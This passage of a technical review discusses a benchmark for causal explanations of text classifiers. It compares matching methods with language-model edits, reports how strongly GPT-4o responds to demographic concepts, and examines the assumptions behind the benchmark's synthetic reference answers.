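| Matching, network fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, network without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease dataset only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

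The best method measures similarity with a DeBERTa network trained to predict the same label as the classifier. One of the five classifiers is also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, and the method's error was only 0.16 there. For GPT-4o it was 0.48, close to the next-best method's 0.52. Some of the average advantage thus comes from using a network much like one of those being explained.

Language-model edits had done best on an earlier benchmark, CEBaB, in which people wrote the counterfactuals for restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues explain that language models edit much as people do, whereas *LIBERTy*'s counterfactuals follow its equations, which Gemini is not given. Gemini therefore has to infer how a change in one concept affects the others, as the vision-language model in FM-CGM does for photographs.

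The main comparison gave Gemini a prompt listing which concepts to keep fixed and which might change as a result of the edit. The paper's text calls this the best of four prompts, but its results were better with a prompt to keep every other concept fixed (an error of 0.54 compared with 0.57, and an order-faithfulness of 0.58 compared with 0.54). Ignoring the indirect effects therefore worked slightly better than guessing them, but not by enough to make editing competitive with the best matching method.

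The same pairs show how strongly each classifier responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o responds little to demographic concepts, probably because of its later training. That holds for CV screening, where it had the weakest response to age of the five classifiers, but it had the strongest response to race in the violence dataset.

### What the reference answers assume

Toker and colleagues call their references "silver" because both the causal model and the texts are artificial. The equations draw on published studies and statistics but needn't be true of real nurses or applicants. This matters little for testing explanations, since an explanation should describe what the classifier does, whether or not what it learned is true.

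A more serious assumption is that GPT-4o changes only what it was asked to change. In one published pair, a male nurse in psychiatry becomes a female nurse in intensive care. The interviewer greets the man as James, but the woman is unnamed. The reference effect includes the classifier's response to such incidental differences. GPT-4o also doesn't always express the concepts in the text. Thirteen annotators found 94% of the concept values in the texts overall, but only 85% in the CV dataset, so some changes to a concept may barely alter the text.

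The references are exact for the declared process, but, as with images, data from that process may not be enough to determine them. An explanation method that learns only from the texts and the classifier's outputs may be unable to tell which text is the counterfactual of which. Part of the gap between the best scores and perfect ones, which Toker and colleagues treat as room for improvement, may be impossible to close without information about how the texts were made.
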